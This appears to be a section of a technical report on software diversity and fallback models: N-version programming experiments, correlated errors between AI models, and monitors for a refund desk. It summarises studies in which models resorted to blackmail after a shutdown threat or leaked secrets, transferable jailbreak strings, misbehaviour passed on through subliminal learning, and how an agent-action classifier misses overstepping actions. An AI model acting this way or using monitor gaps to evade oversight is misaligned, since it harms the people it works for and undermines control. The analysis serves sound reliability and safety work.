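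Cai and colleagues' estimate of the benefit is less reliable than their failure counts. They calculate that a three-version system is 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than a single version. Part of the calculation spreads the 57 shared failures over all 5,984 possible groups of three, as if each failure affected only one group. But two programs that fail together outvote any third, so each of the two pairs that failed together affects all 32 groups that contain it. With this correction, a majority vote fails about 0.3 times in 100,000 inputs, compared with an average of 139 for a single version, an improvement of about 460-fold. Cai and colleagues also give the NASA programs' average failure rate as 6.9%, whereas Knight and Leveson give 0.6%, which fits the roughly 100,000 NASA failures that the Hong Kong paper itself reports. The Hong Kong programs were therefore about four times as reliable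 as NASA's, rather than 50 times.

The improvement is impressive even after the correction, but much of it comes from the 30 programs that never failed. Anyone who could have identified one of those programs could have used it alone, without voting, and had no failures.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that diversity is worth the money even though versions don't fail independently, especially where failure is expensive. He compared spending the same budget on three ordinary versions combined by a vote with spending it on one better version. If the three versions are 20 times as reliable as one ordinary version, and the best available methods could make a single version only 10 times as reliable, the three versions are the better choice.

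In the Knight and Leveson data, an average single version failed on 698 inputs in a million, while an average group of three versions, voting, failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been nearly 500-fold. Still, few methods of improving a single program can be expected to achieve a factor of 19.

Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual versions improved. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) tested this by removing the worst programs from the Knight and Leveson data, as a stand-in for a better development process. Removing the single worst program reduced the advantage from 19-fold to 11-fold. The advantage reached a low of 7-fold with the four worst removed, then rose unevenly to 92-fold with 15 removed. By then the vote failed so rarely that its failure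 rate was based on only a few failures.

NASA's data showed the opposite. The NASA team tested its programs in six conditions that differed in how many sensors had failed. Voting improved reliability about twofold in the condition where a single version failed 38 times in a million, and 64-fold where it failed 6,387 times in a million. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve, and that no one can tell in advance which will happen. The improvement measured on one set of systems is therefore a poor guide to the improvement voting would bring to a more reliable set.

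The comparison also depends on how well the buyer can pick out the best program. Eight of the 27 students' programs failed less often than the average group of three. The acceptance test couldn't identify them, because its 200 inputs were too few to distinguish a program that fails once in a thousand inputs from one that never fails. An operator with a large archive of past cases and known correct answers can compare programs much more accurately, and should find out how good the best single system is before paying for a second.

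### AI agents as the programmers

Coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce. Ron and colleagues gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked each model to write the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Twelve of the rest produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

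The admitted programs were mostly better than the students'. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed in a million tests, so the median number of failures was zero, compared with 97 for the students' programs. But there were 429 coincident failures, nearly four times as many as would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Three of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the mistake recurred in two of them. The right test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, a faulty program wrongly reports that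 the points don't fit. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. Mean failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But much of the single-program mean comes from one program, which failed 10,469 times and contributes 218 of the 387. The other 47 programs average 173 failures.

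The 95th percentile was only slightly lower for groups of three, at 419 failures, than for single programs, at 429. Voting removed almost all the failures that occurred in only one program, including about 10,000 from the worst one, but it did not correct the shared fault in any group where two members had it.

A simple explanation fits the published totals almost exactly. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs, including the worst, fail on the same 419 inputs, and that two other programs both fail on ten further inputs. Then 5,406 of the three-program groups contain at least two of the 18 and fail on all 419 inputs. The mean is 130.99 failures per group, and 11,844 groups have no failures. Both figures match the paper. If this explanation is right, a program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared fault, and a vote among three programs has a 31% chance of failing because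 of it. If the worst program had not passed the acceptance test, voting would have cut the mean number of failures only from 173 to about 123.

In the same reconstruction, the agent-written programs failed about half as often as the students' programs, but an average pair of them failed together on about 57 inputs in a million, compared with 13 for an average pair of student programs. The average shared-failure rate was about 15% for the agents and 2% for the students, so the agents' mistakes were much more alike.

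No particular pair of programs had a rate close to 15%. If the main program had only the circle fault, a fallback with the same fault failed every time the main program did, while a fallback without it never failed on those inputs. About a third of the other programs had the fault. An operator could have learned which kind of fallback it had from a few dozen test cases with three points in a long, thin triangle. Random testing would have been slower, because only 419 of a million random inputs expose the fault.

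These results come from one specification, and newer models have since replaced those that wrote the programs. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so another run would probably give different counts.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Nogueira and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with smaller programs. They had twelve models try to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt and five attempts for each combination. They either simply asked for a solution, asked the model to reason step by step, or asked for something unconventional. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests and formed groups of three and five from the rest.

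Average reliability is the share of cases in which a program or group of programs passed every test for its problem. It rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, which implies that reliability would have reached about 0.95 if failures had been independent. Three programs had already achieved 43%, so the last two added very little.

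The experiment covered every combination of model, language and prompt, so its results can show which kinds of difference matter. The table gives the share of the independent gain that groups of five achieved.

| What varied | Same within the group | Mixed within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models nearly doubled the benefit. Changing the language helped a little, and prompting a model to be unconventional hardly helped at all. Some pairs of models did much better than others. Groups built from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, reached 0.69. One pair of weak models did worse with five votes than with a single program.

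These shares measure the benefit of voting, not the reliability of the result. Groups of five from a single model had a higher average reliability than mixed groups, 0.94 against 0.91, largely because the strongest models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and no combination beat it. The best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. These results support the old argument for one good version, at least for voting on these problems. A weaker model with different failures can still be useful as a fallback, because a fallback takes over only after a monitor has flagged a problem.

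In the anti-missile experiment, changing the language made about as little difference. Among pairs in which both programs had some failures, 55% of those in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of those in the same language. A misconception about circles can produce the same fault in Pascal as in Rust. Changing the agent also made only a modest difference on average, with identical failures in 55% of pairs from different agents and 65% of pairs from the same one. The one large exception was OpenAI's Codex, which ran only OpenAI's models and whose 11 admitted programs all had no failures. Any of them would have worked every time as a fallback for a program with the circle fault, while a program picked from the other agents' output would have had the same fault nearly half the time. A different supplier is therefore a reasonable place to look for a fallback,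 but only a test can show whether a particular model lacks the main system's fault.

Hard inputs weaken the protection further. Nogueira and colleagues report an average z-statistic of 2.04 between pairs of programs on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The correlation on edge cases was only somewhat stronger, because z grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge-case tests per problem. The same degree of correlation would have produced a z of about 3.0. Using different models still helped on edge cases, where the gap in z between same-model and mixed pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.36 on ordinary tests, though the number of tests again accounts for part of the increase.

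Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, which depended on how values were arranged on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying flaw: they relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. The programs were somewhat diverse on the tests as run, but a different mix of inputs could make them fail together. An operator who saw only the test results might have missed this risk and thought the programs usefully diverse.

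### What the specification contributes

Separate teams normally work from the same specification, so a flaw in it is an obvious possible cause when they make the same mistake. The evidence that specifications cause shared faults is mixed. Knight and Leveson examined the common faults in their programs and judged that none came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. In the NASA project, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* counted 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were shared to some degree. Most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. The much lower overlap in the Hong Kong experiment is consistent with the idea that correcting the specification helped, but the programmers' training, the programming language and the team size had also changed.

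Ron and colleagues attribute most of their coincident failures to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis supports this for only a minority of the faults. The specification doesn't say exactly how to compare angles in two of the conditions, and two plausible readings give different answers in borderline cases. The circle error, however, dominates the results, and there the programs gave wrong answers to a question with a definite answer, whether points fit inside a circle. A clearer sentence might have prevented the mistake, and a worked example with a thin triangle surely would have, but the specification was hard to implement rather than unclear.

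Adding detail about how a program should work leaves programmers fewer chances to misunderstand the task, but also fewer chances to solve it differently. The Los Angeles flight-control specification ran to 64 pages, compared with 6 for the anti-missile program, and it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values. Knight and Leveson argue in their reply that this made the six designs practically identical. The safer course is to follow the original rule of N-version programming, which leaves the method open, and to use the extra detail to specify the right answers in awkward cases. For a refund desk, that means stating what a customer is owed when an order was paid half by gift card and half by a card that has since expired.

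The specification can also be written more than once. Kelly and Avizienis tried three specifications in three different notations, but one person wrote them all, so any misconception that person had could appear in all three. Knight and Leveson describe a more promising approach, in which C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language and compared them mathematically before any programming began. The comparison exposed errors while they were still easy to fix.

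None of these experiments could measure the harm from a specification that is clear but wrong. They scored each program against a reference built to the same specification, so a program that followed a mistaken rule counted as correct. If a shop's written policy gives the wrong refund limit, two models from different companies will both apply it, their answers will agree, and a test based on that policy will record no failure.

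## Whether AI models from different developers fail independently

In those experiments, AI models wrote programs that others then tested, whereas models on a refund desk read and answer the tickets themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and three colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether models used in this way make the same mistakes. It covers more than 350 models, most of them through two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to the same multiple-choice questions.

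On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the average match rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picking. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

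Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others, or because the answer key is faulty. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but an operator who finds two good models agreeing on an answer marked wrong should check the answer key first.

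Kim and colleagues also tested what makes two models agree when both are wrong. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. These effects are small compared with the average agreement rates of 42% and 60%, so most of the agreement remains when the models come from different developers.

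Accuracy mattered more, especially when both models were accurate. The table below applies the study's regression coefficients to two models from different developers, where "strong" means one standard deviation more accurate than average and "weak" means one less. The last column gives the correlation between two models' differences from human ratings in a separate test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

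| Pair | Hugging Face: same wrong answer | Helm: same wrong answer | Résumés: correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 44.8% | 73.7% | 0.74 |
| One strong, one weak | 37.5% | 57.6% | 0.61 |
| Both weak | 39.4% | 51.9% | 0.65 |

In a simulation based on the résumé data, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews, but around 20% had none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom every firm should have rejected, but a strong applicant whom one model underrates can't rely on the next model to rate them correctly.

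### When two wrong answers count as the same

A 60% agreement rate does not mean that a fallback fails on 60% of the main system's failures. It describes only the cases in which both have already failed. A second widely used measure mixes the two questions together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

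$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so if they were independent and equally likely to pick each wrong option. A value of 0 means no more agreement than their accuracy predicts, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, but the metric also works with the chosen answers alone.

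Suppose two models each pick one of four refund destinations for 100 orders, and each gets 80 right. Independent models would agree on the right destination for 64 orders and on the same wrong one for about 1.3, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. Now suppose both models are right on 72 orders and both are wrong on 12, and they pick the same wrong destination on 9 of those 12. Then $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.81 and the CAPA score, $\kappa_p$, is 0.45. If their wrong destinations had differed on all 12, $\kappa_p$ would be 0.19. In both cases, the second model fails on 12 of the 20 orders the first gets wrong, a shared-failure rate of 60%. When the CAPA score is low, comparing the two models' answers can catch more of their shared errors, but the fallback may be no more likely to get those orders right.

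Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the group, the more similar its models' mistakes were. This held on two benchmarks and within individual subjects.

They also found that models favor similar models when grading answers. Nine models judged free-text answers from up to 39 others without seeing the correct answers, and gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84. Much of that arises because accurate judges resemble accurate models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a much larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model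 scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%. A monitor built on a model similar to the main system is therefore likely to miss some of the main system's errors, and a similar fallback model may repeat the errors that the monitor catches.

### Models of late 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these two studies are now obsolete, but later studies have found the same pattern. Its strength varies a good deal by task.

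*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that law students and lawyers wrote for the study. When models got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was less accurate than the best single model, which got 90.5% right. The models did far worse when they had to write their own answers, with none scoring above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Therefore, if models rarely fail together on multiple-choice questions, that is no evidence that they rarely fail together when they write freely, as they would to a customer.

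Overlap was less severe in calculation. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between which problems they got right and wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all gave the same wrong answer on 530 mathematics problems. On six of 198 graduate-level science questions, all four gave the same answer and were marked wrong, but two of those answers were correct and only formatted differently from the answer key. In another, all four gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram. The models had learned the same conventions, which a fifth model from another company would probably have followed too.

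*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This shows that a second model adds little to a forecast. But a forecasting error depends on the outcome as well as on the forecast. If two well-informed forecasters both put an event at 60% and it doesn't happen, they have made the same error without sharing any flaw. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of whether models will fail together on refunds, where the records contain the right answer.

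Several recent studies test models as judges, a task similar to monitoring. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between judges based on leading commercial models from different providers and 0.40 between judges that were all Gemini models, so using different providers did not lower the correlation. The correlation between the leading models and open-weight models (which developers publish for anyone to run) was only 0.07.

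A correlation can be turned into the shared-failure rate that an operator needs. If two systems each fail on a share $p$ of inputs and their failures have correlation $\varphi$, the definition of $\varphi$ gives

$$\text{shared-failure rate} = p + \varphi(1 - p).$$

When failures are rare, the shared-failure rate is roughly equal to the correlation. A panel of one GPT, one Claude and one Grok judge had an average accuracy of 92% and an average correlation of 0.56, which implies that one of them would fail on about 60% of the cases another got wrong. An open-weight judge might fail on 20% of cases, compared with 8% for the commercial judges, but if its errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with theirs, it would fail on about 30% of the cases that a commercial judge got wrong. The less accurate model would then be the better fallback, if it took over only after a real failure.

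The strong judges were still the better choice for voting. The GPT, Claude and Grok panel reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a larger panel that mixed commercial and open-weight judges reached 91.5%. The improvement over a single judge was slight, because correlated votes carry less information. A panel of $n$ judges with average correlation $\rho$ is worth $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent votes, which is 1.4 for these three judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth about 2.2 independent votes. That panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member, and no method of weighting the votes could make up for the missing information.

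Even a different kind of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised models sold for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Passing cases from one kind of model to the other, much as a fallback arrangement does, brought only small gains.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* suggests that differences in how models write can help an operator a little in choosing a good fallback, if those differences are measured the right way. The study collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including GPT-5.6. To compare two responses, it compressed them separately and then together. If each takes up 1,000 bytes alone and the pair takes up 1,400, the distance is 0.4, because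 the second response adds 400 bytes not already in the first. The study then removed the part of the distance that remains when the bytes are shuffled, which reflects only how often each character occurs.

On ten unrelated benchmarks, the pairs furthest apart on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the closest pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). Even the most distant pairs made the same mistakes more often than would be expected by chance. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was only −0.22, so the measure could help to shortlist fallback models but isn't enough on its own to choose one.

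Differences in meaning, however, predicted almost nothing about shared failures. This matters because a well-known 2025 paper argued that language models have become an "Artificial Hivemind" whose open-ended answers are much alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the apparent sameness comes from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, though a weaker effect remained in a fairer comparison. Whichever paper is right, two models can phrase an apology to a customer in the same way and still make different mistakes about the refund.

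### Are stronger models more alike or more distinct?

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that accurate models make mistakes that are more alike. Nogueira et al. studied generated code and concluded that stronger models fail in more distinct ways. These findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they concern different pairs of models.

Goel and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models, while Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the others in their set of twelve, most of which were considerably weaker. In the latter study, the pair with the least correlated failures was GPT-OSS, which solved 80% of the problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 45%. The most correlated pair they report from different developers was two weak models. Kim and colleagues' regressions show a similar pattern on two of their three data sets, where errors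 are less correlated between a strong model and a weak one than between two strong models or two weak ones. The judging study found the same contrast in newer models, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.07.

The choice of measure exaggerates the difference. Nogueira and colleagues used a z-statistic whose maximum is low when one program fails far more tests than the other. They ran ten ordinary tests per problem. If two programs each fail only one test, and it is the same test, z is 3.0. If a strong program fails one test and a weak program fails that test and four others, z is only 1.0, even though the weak program still fails whenever the strong one does. So a strong model can look distinct from weaker ones just because it fails less often. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the GPT-OSS and Gemini pair also gained more from voting than other pairs did.

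The tasks and models also differ. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, often including one designed to mislead, and models that know enough to rule out the implausible options will tend to choose that one together. A program can be wrong in many more ways, and Nogueira and colleagues checked only whether two programs failed the same test, not whether they gave the same wrong output. The leaderboards included hundreds of mostly older models, while the code study tested twelve, the newest from late 2025.

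When an operator's main system is one of the strongest models available, the evidence favours considering fallback models other than its closest competitors. A somewhat weaker model may share fewer of the main system's failures, but it will also add more of its own. This makes false alarms more harmful, because each one replaces a correct answer with one from a less reliable system.

### Shared misbehaviour

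All of these figures concern mistakes, where the model tries to give the right answer and fails. A fallback arrangement also has to deal with a model that does something its operator would forbid. Two models getting the same exam questions wrong is weak evidence about whether they would misbehave in the same situations.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known test of several developers' models in the same situation. It placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated workplaces where they faced obstacles to their goals (announcement reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets to a competitor. In the main blackmail scenario, a model with access to company email learns that an executive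 plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

If Claude Opus 4 were the main system and the operator switched to GPT-4.1 in this exact situation, the fallback would do the same thing four times out of five. Neither model influenced the other, so their failures on this one input are independent, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but the fallback is nearly useless because the input is hard for both.

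Blackmail rates can differ widely between models from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 80% of runs of the original scenario. The company's reasoning models had often misread that scenario, so Anthropic adapted it for them. In the adapted version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that training methods within a company can matter more than which company developed the model.

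These rates don't measure how often two models would misbehave together in ordinary use. Suppose an operator tests two models in ten situations, and each model misbehaves in 80% of runs in one situation and never in the other nine. Each then misbehaves in 8% of runs overall. The shared-failure rate is 80% if that situation is the same for both models and zero if it is different. To find out which, the operator would need each model's rate in many situations, including routine ones. Anthropic's scenarios were extreme by design and left the models few good options, and in 2025 the company knew of no such behaviour in real use. The study also tested each model alone. A fallback that takes over from a misbehaving model, and does not itself face a shutdown, might act differently.

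### Hostile inputs that work on several models

An attacker's input that makes one model misbehave sometimes works on others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses using separate models to write, defend and attack software, warns that models from several vendors all remain exposed to such attacks.

The classic measurements come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that made small open models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models. When they tried several strings per request, they succeeded on nearly 90% of requests with GPT-3.5, two-thirds with Google's PaLM 2, and about half with GPT-4, but only about 2% with Claude 2.

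The strings were selected because they worked on the open models, so these figures approximate the shared-failure rates an operator would see with an open model as the main system. The rates range from very low to very high, and an operator could not have predicted them from anything about the vendors. The specific rates are out of date, because all of these models are obsolete and developers have since trained newer ones to resist such strings. An operator can measure the current rate for its own pair by collecting inputs that have defeated the main system and running them on the fallback.

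That rate will change once attackers know that a second model takes over, because they can then search for a message that defeats both. Tests that attack only the main system therefore give a lower limit on the risk from someone who has studied the whole arrangement.

### Where the overlap comes from

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists three reasons why having different developers is weak evidence that models fail independently. Developers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models or on each other's outputs, and test against the same benchmarks. Common benchmarks matter because developers tend to fix the faults that the benchmarks reveal, so the faults that the benchmarks don't reveal remain in every model.

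Training a model on another model's outputs directly passes on the other model's errors. Vicuna, one of the open models that Zou and colleagues attacked, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and they suggested that this was one reason their attack strings worked so well on OpenAI's models. Buyers often can't see such connections. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models. Whatever the reason for the similarity, pairing them would have given an operator almost no diversity.

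Jo and colleagues also found evidence that a model's origins matter. Adjusting for the difficulty of each question removed much of the excess agreement in their data, but the Hugging Face models still fell into two clusters. The clusters followed developer and model family rather than strengths in particular subjects.

Preference training may also make models more similar. After learning from raw text, most models are trained further using ratings of their answers from people or other models, and developers reward similar qualities, such as helpfulness and a confident tone. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with capability among models trained to follow instructions, whose training usually includes this stage. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that switching to a different architecture may not restore much diversity. The training data and the goals of training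 are therefore more likely causes than the shared transformer design, though the evidence is thin.

The operator also makes models more likely to fail together by giving them the same tools and prompts. Two unrelated models that query the same order database will both act on an outdated record. Leaderboards don't measure this because they test models without the operator's tools. Shared tools and prompts are also the easiest cause of shared failures to remove. The fallback can read the payment processor's records instead of the shop's copy, and a different person can write its instructions from the refund policy.

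Researchers can't yet say how much each cause contributes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists several possible causes of the errors its judges shared, including overly literal reading, common training data and disagreement among the human raters, and concludes that its data can't separate them. An operator can measure a shared-failure rate without separating the causes, but has to repeat the measurement whenever either vendor updates its model.

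### Traits that pass between related models

Models from one family can also acquire the same fault through what Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs are unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, and not only when asked for its favourite animal.

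The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in smaller open models. The trait generally did not pass between a teacher and a student that came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that had learned to misbehave. Those students gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed suspicious sequences from the numbers.

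The scope of the effect is disputed. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, a model whose developer retrained all its weights may be unaffected. But operators rarely know which method a developer used, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

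For a refund desk, the risk is greatest when the fallback is a smaller model that has the same base as the main system and learned from its outputs. Suppose the main system has developed a habit of buying good ratings with refunds. Even if its developer removed every mention of refunds and ratings from the smaller model's training data, the smaller model might still pick up the habit. An earlier version finished before the habit arose can't have picked it up this way, though it may have the same fault for other reasons. A model with a different base is largely protected from this kind of transfer, even if it learned from the main system's outputs, but it can still learn any fault that those outputs openly show.

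## Deciding when to switch: monitors and disagreement between models

Even a fallback that doesn't share the main system's fault is useless until a monitor triggers the switch. Designers can choose from several triggers, which use different evidence and so miss different failures.

| Trigger | Example on a refund desk | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on an action | Block any refund to a card that didn't pay for the order | Harm that no rule describes |
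| Acceptance test on an output | Check that the refund is no larger than the payment | Wrong results that look plausible |
| Classifier | A model reads the conversation and judges whether policy allows the refund | Cases that its examples or instructions don't cover |
| Disagreement between models | Other models propose a refund from the same records, and the desk pauses if the proposals differ | Errors that the models share |

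### Rules, tests and classifiers

Fixed rules take little compute, and neither a customer nor an agent can get an exception by arguing for one. But a broadly worded permission can let almost anything through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for a coding agent that applies fixed rules first. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without further checks. The monitor suspends any user's rule that allows all Python scripts, because a script can do whatever the other rules forbid.

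An acceptance test, like the one in a recovery block, checks the result, so it will pass a refund that is a plausible size but for the wrong item.

A classifier can handle cases that are hard to write as rules. Developers either train one on labelled examples or give a general language model written criteria, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the text the agent has retrieved, which might contain an attack. As a result, it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one the agent made up.

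This classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A refund classifier could make the same mistake if a customer wrote "please sort this out" and the agent took that as consent to receive store credit.

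Human approval may be a weak trigger for switching to a fallback. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Still, if a refund desk asks staff to approve every payment, they will probably stop reading the requests carefully.

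### Self-checks compared with voting

Programmers can also put tests inside a program to check its intermediate results. *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990) compared such self-checks with voting. Each of 24 programmers wrote checks using only the specification of Knight and Leveson's anti-missile program, then read one of the existing programs and added checks to it.

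Neither self-checks nor voting could replace the other. The self-checks missed many faults that voting had exposed, but they also found faults that a vote among 28 versions had missed on a million random inputs. Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the self-checks' access to a program's internal state, whereas a vote compares only final results. Voting can't be extended to the internal states of separately designed programs, because those states need not match.

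The quality of the checks varied greatly between programmers. Some checks that could have worked were in the wrong place in the program, and many raised false alarms. Checks based on the specification did worse alone than when combined with checks based on reading the code.

The same difference applies to AI agents. An agent might look up the wrong order and still propose the right amount because the two orders cost the same. Comparing proposed amounts would miss the error, but checking the order number against the customer's request would catch it.

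### How ensemble disagreement works

Ensemble disagreement means using differences between several models' outputs as a sign of error. The basic procedure is short:

1. Several models receive the same input. None sees the others' answers, and none can act on its own.
2. A program compares the answers and calculates a disagreement score.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor sets the main system's answer aside.

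The simplest way to score disagreement is to take a vote. If the main system proposes a refund to a gift card and two of four other models propose a refund to a credit card, half of the other models disagree with the main system. Voting works well for short answers such as an amount or a destination, but it can count two models as disagreeing when they write the same offer in different words.

For longer answers, the program can compare meanings. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how similar the lists are. They then calculate

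$$\text{self-disagreement} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{own}}, \qquad \text{total disagreement} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{other}},$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ is the average similarity among the main model's own repeated answers and $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$ is their average similarity to other models' answers. Suppose the main model offers a credit card refund every time, with an average similarity of 0.95, but its answers have a similarity of only 0.60 to those of other models. Its self-disagreement is 0.05, which looks reassuring. The total is 0.40, and the gap of 0.35 is the warning that repeated sampling alone would have missed.

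A cheaper method uses predicted probabilities. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the main model's answer without writing one of its own. At each token (a word or part of a word), the second model assigns a probability $p_t$ to what the main model wrote. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

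If a two-token answer gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is about 1.2. If the second probability is 0.01 instead, the score rises to about 10.5. The operator needs access to a second model's token probabilities, and a correct answer can get a high score if its phrasing is unfamiliar.

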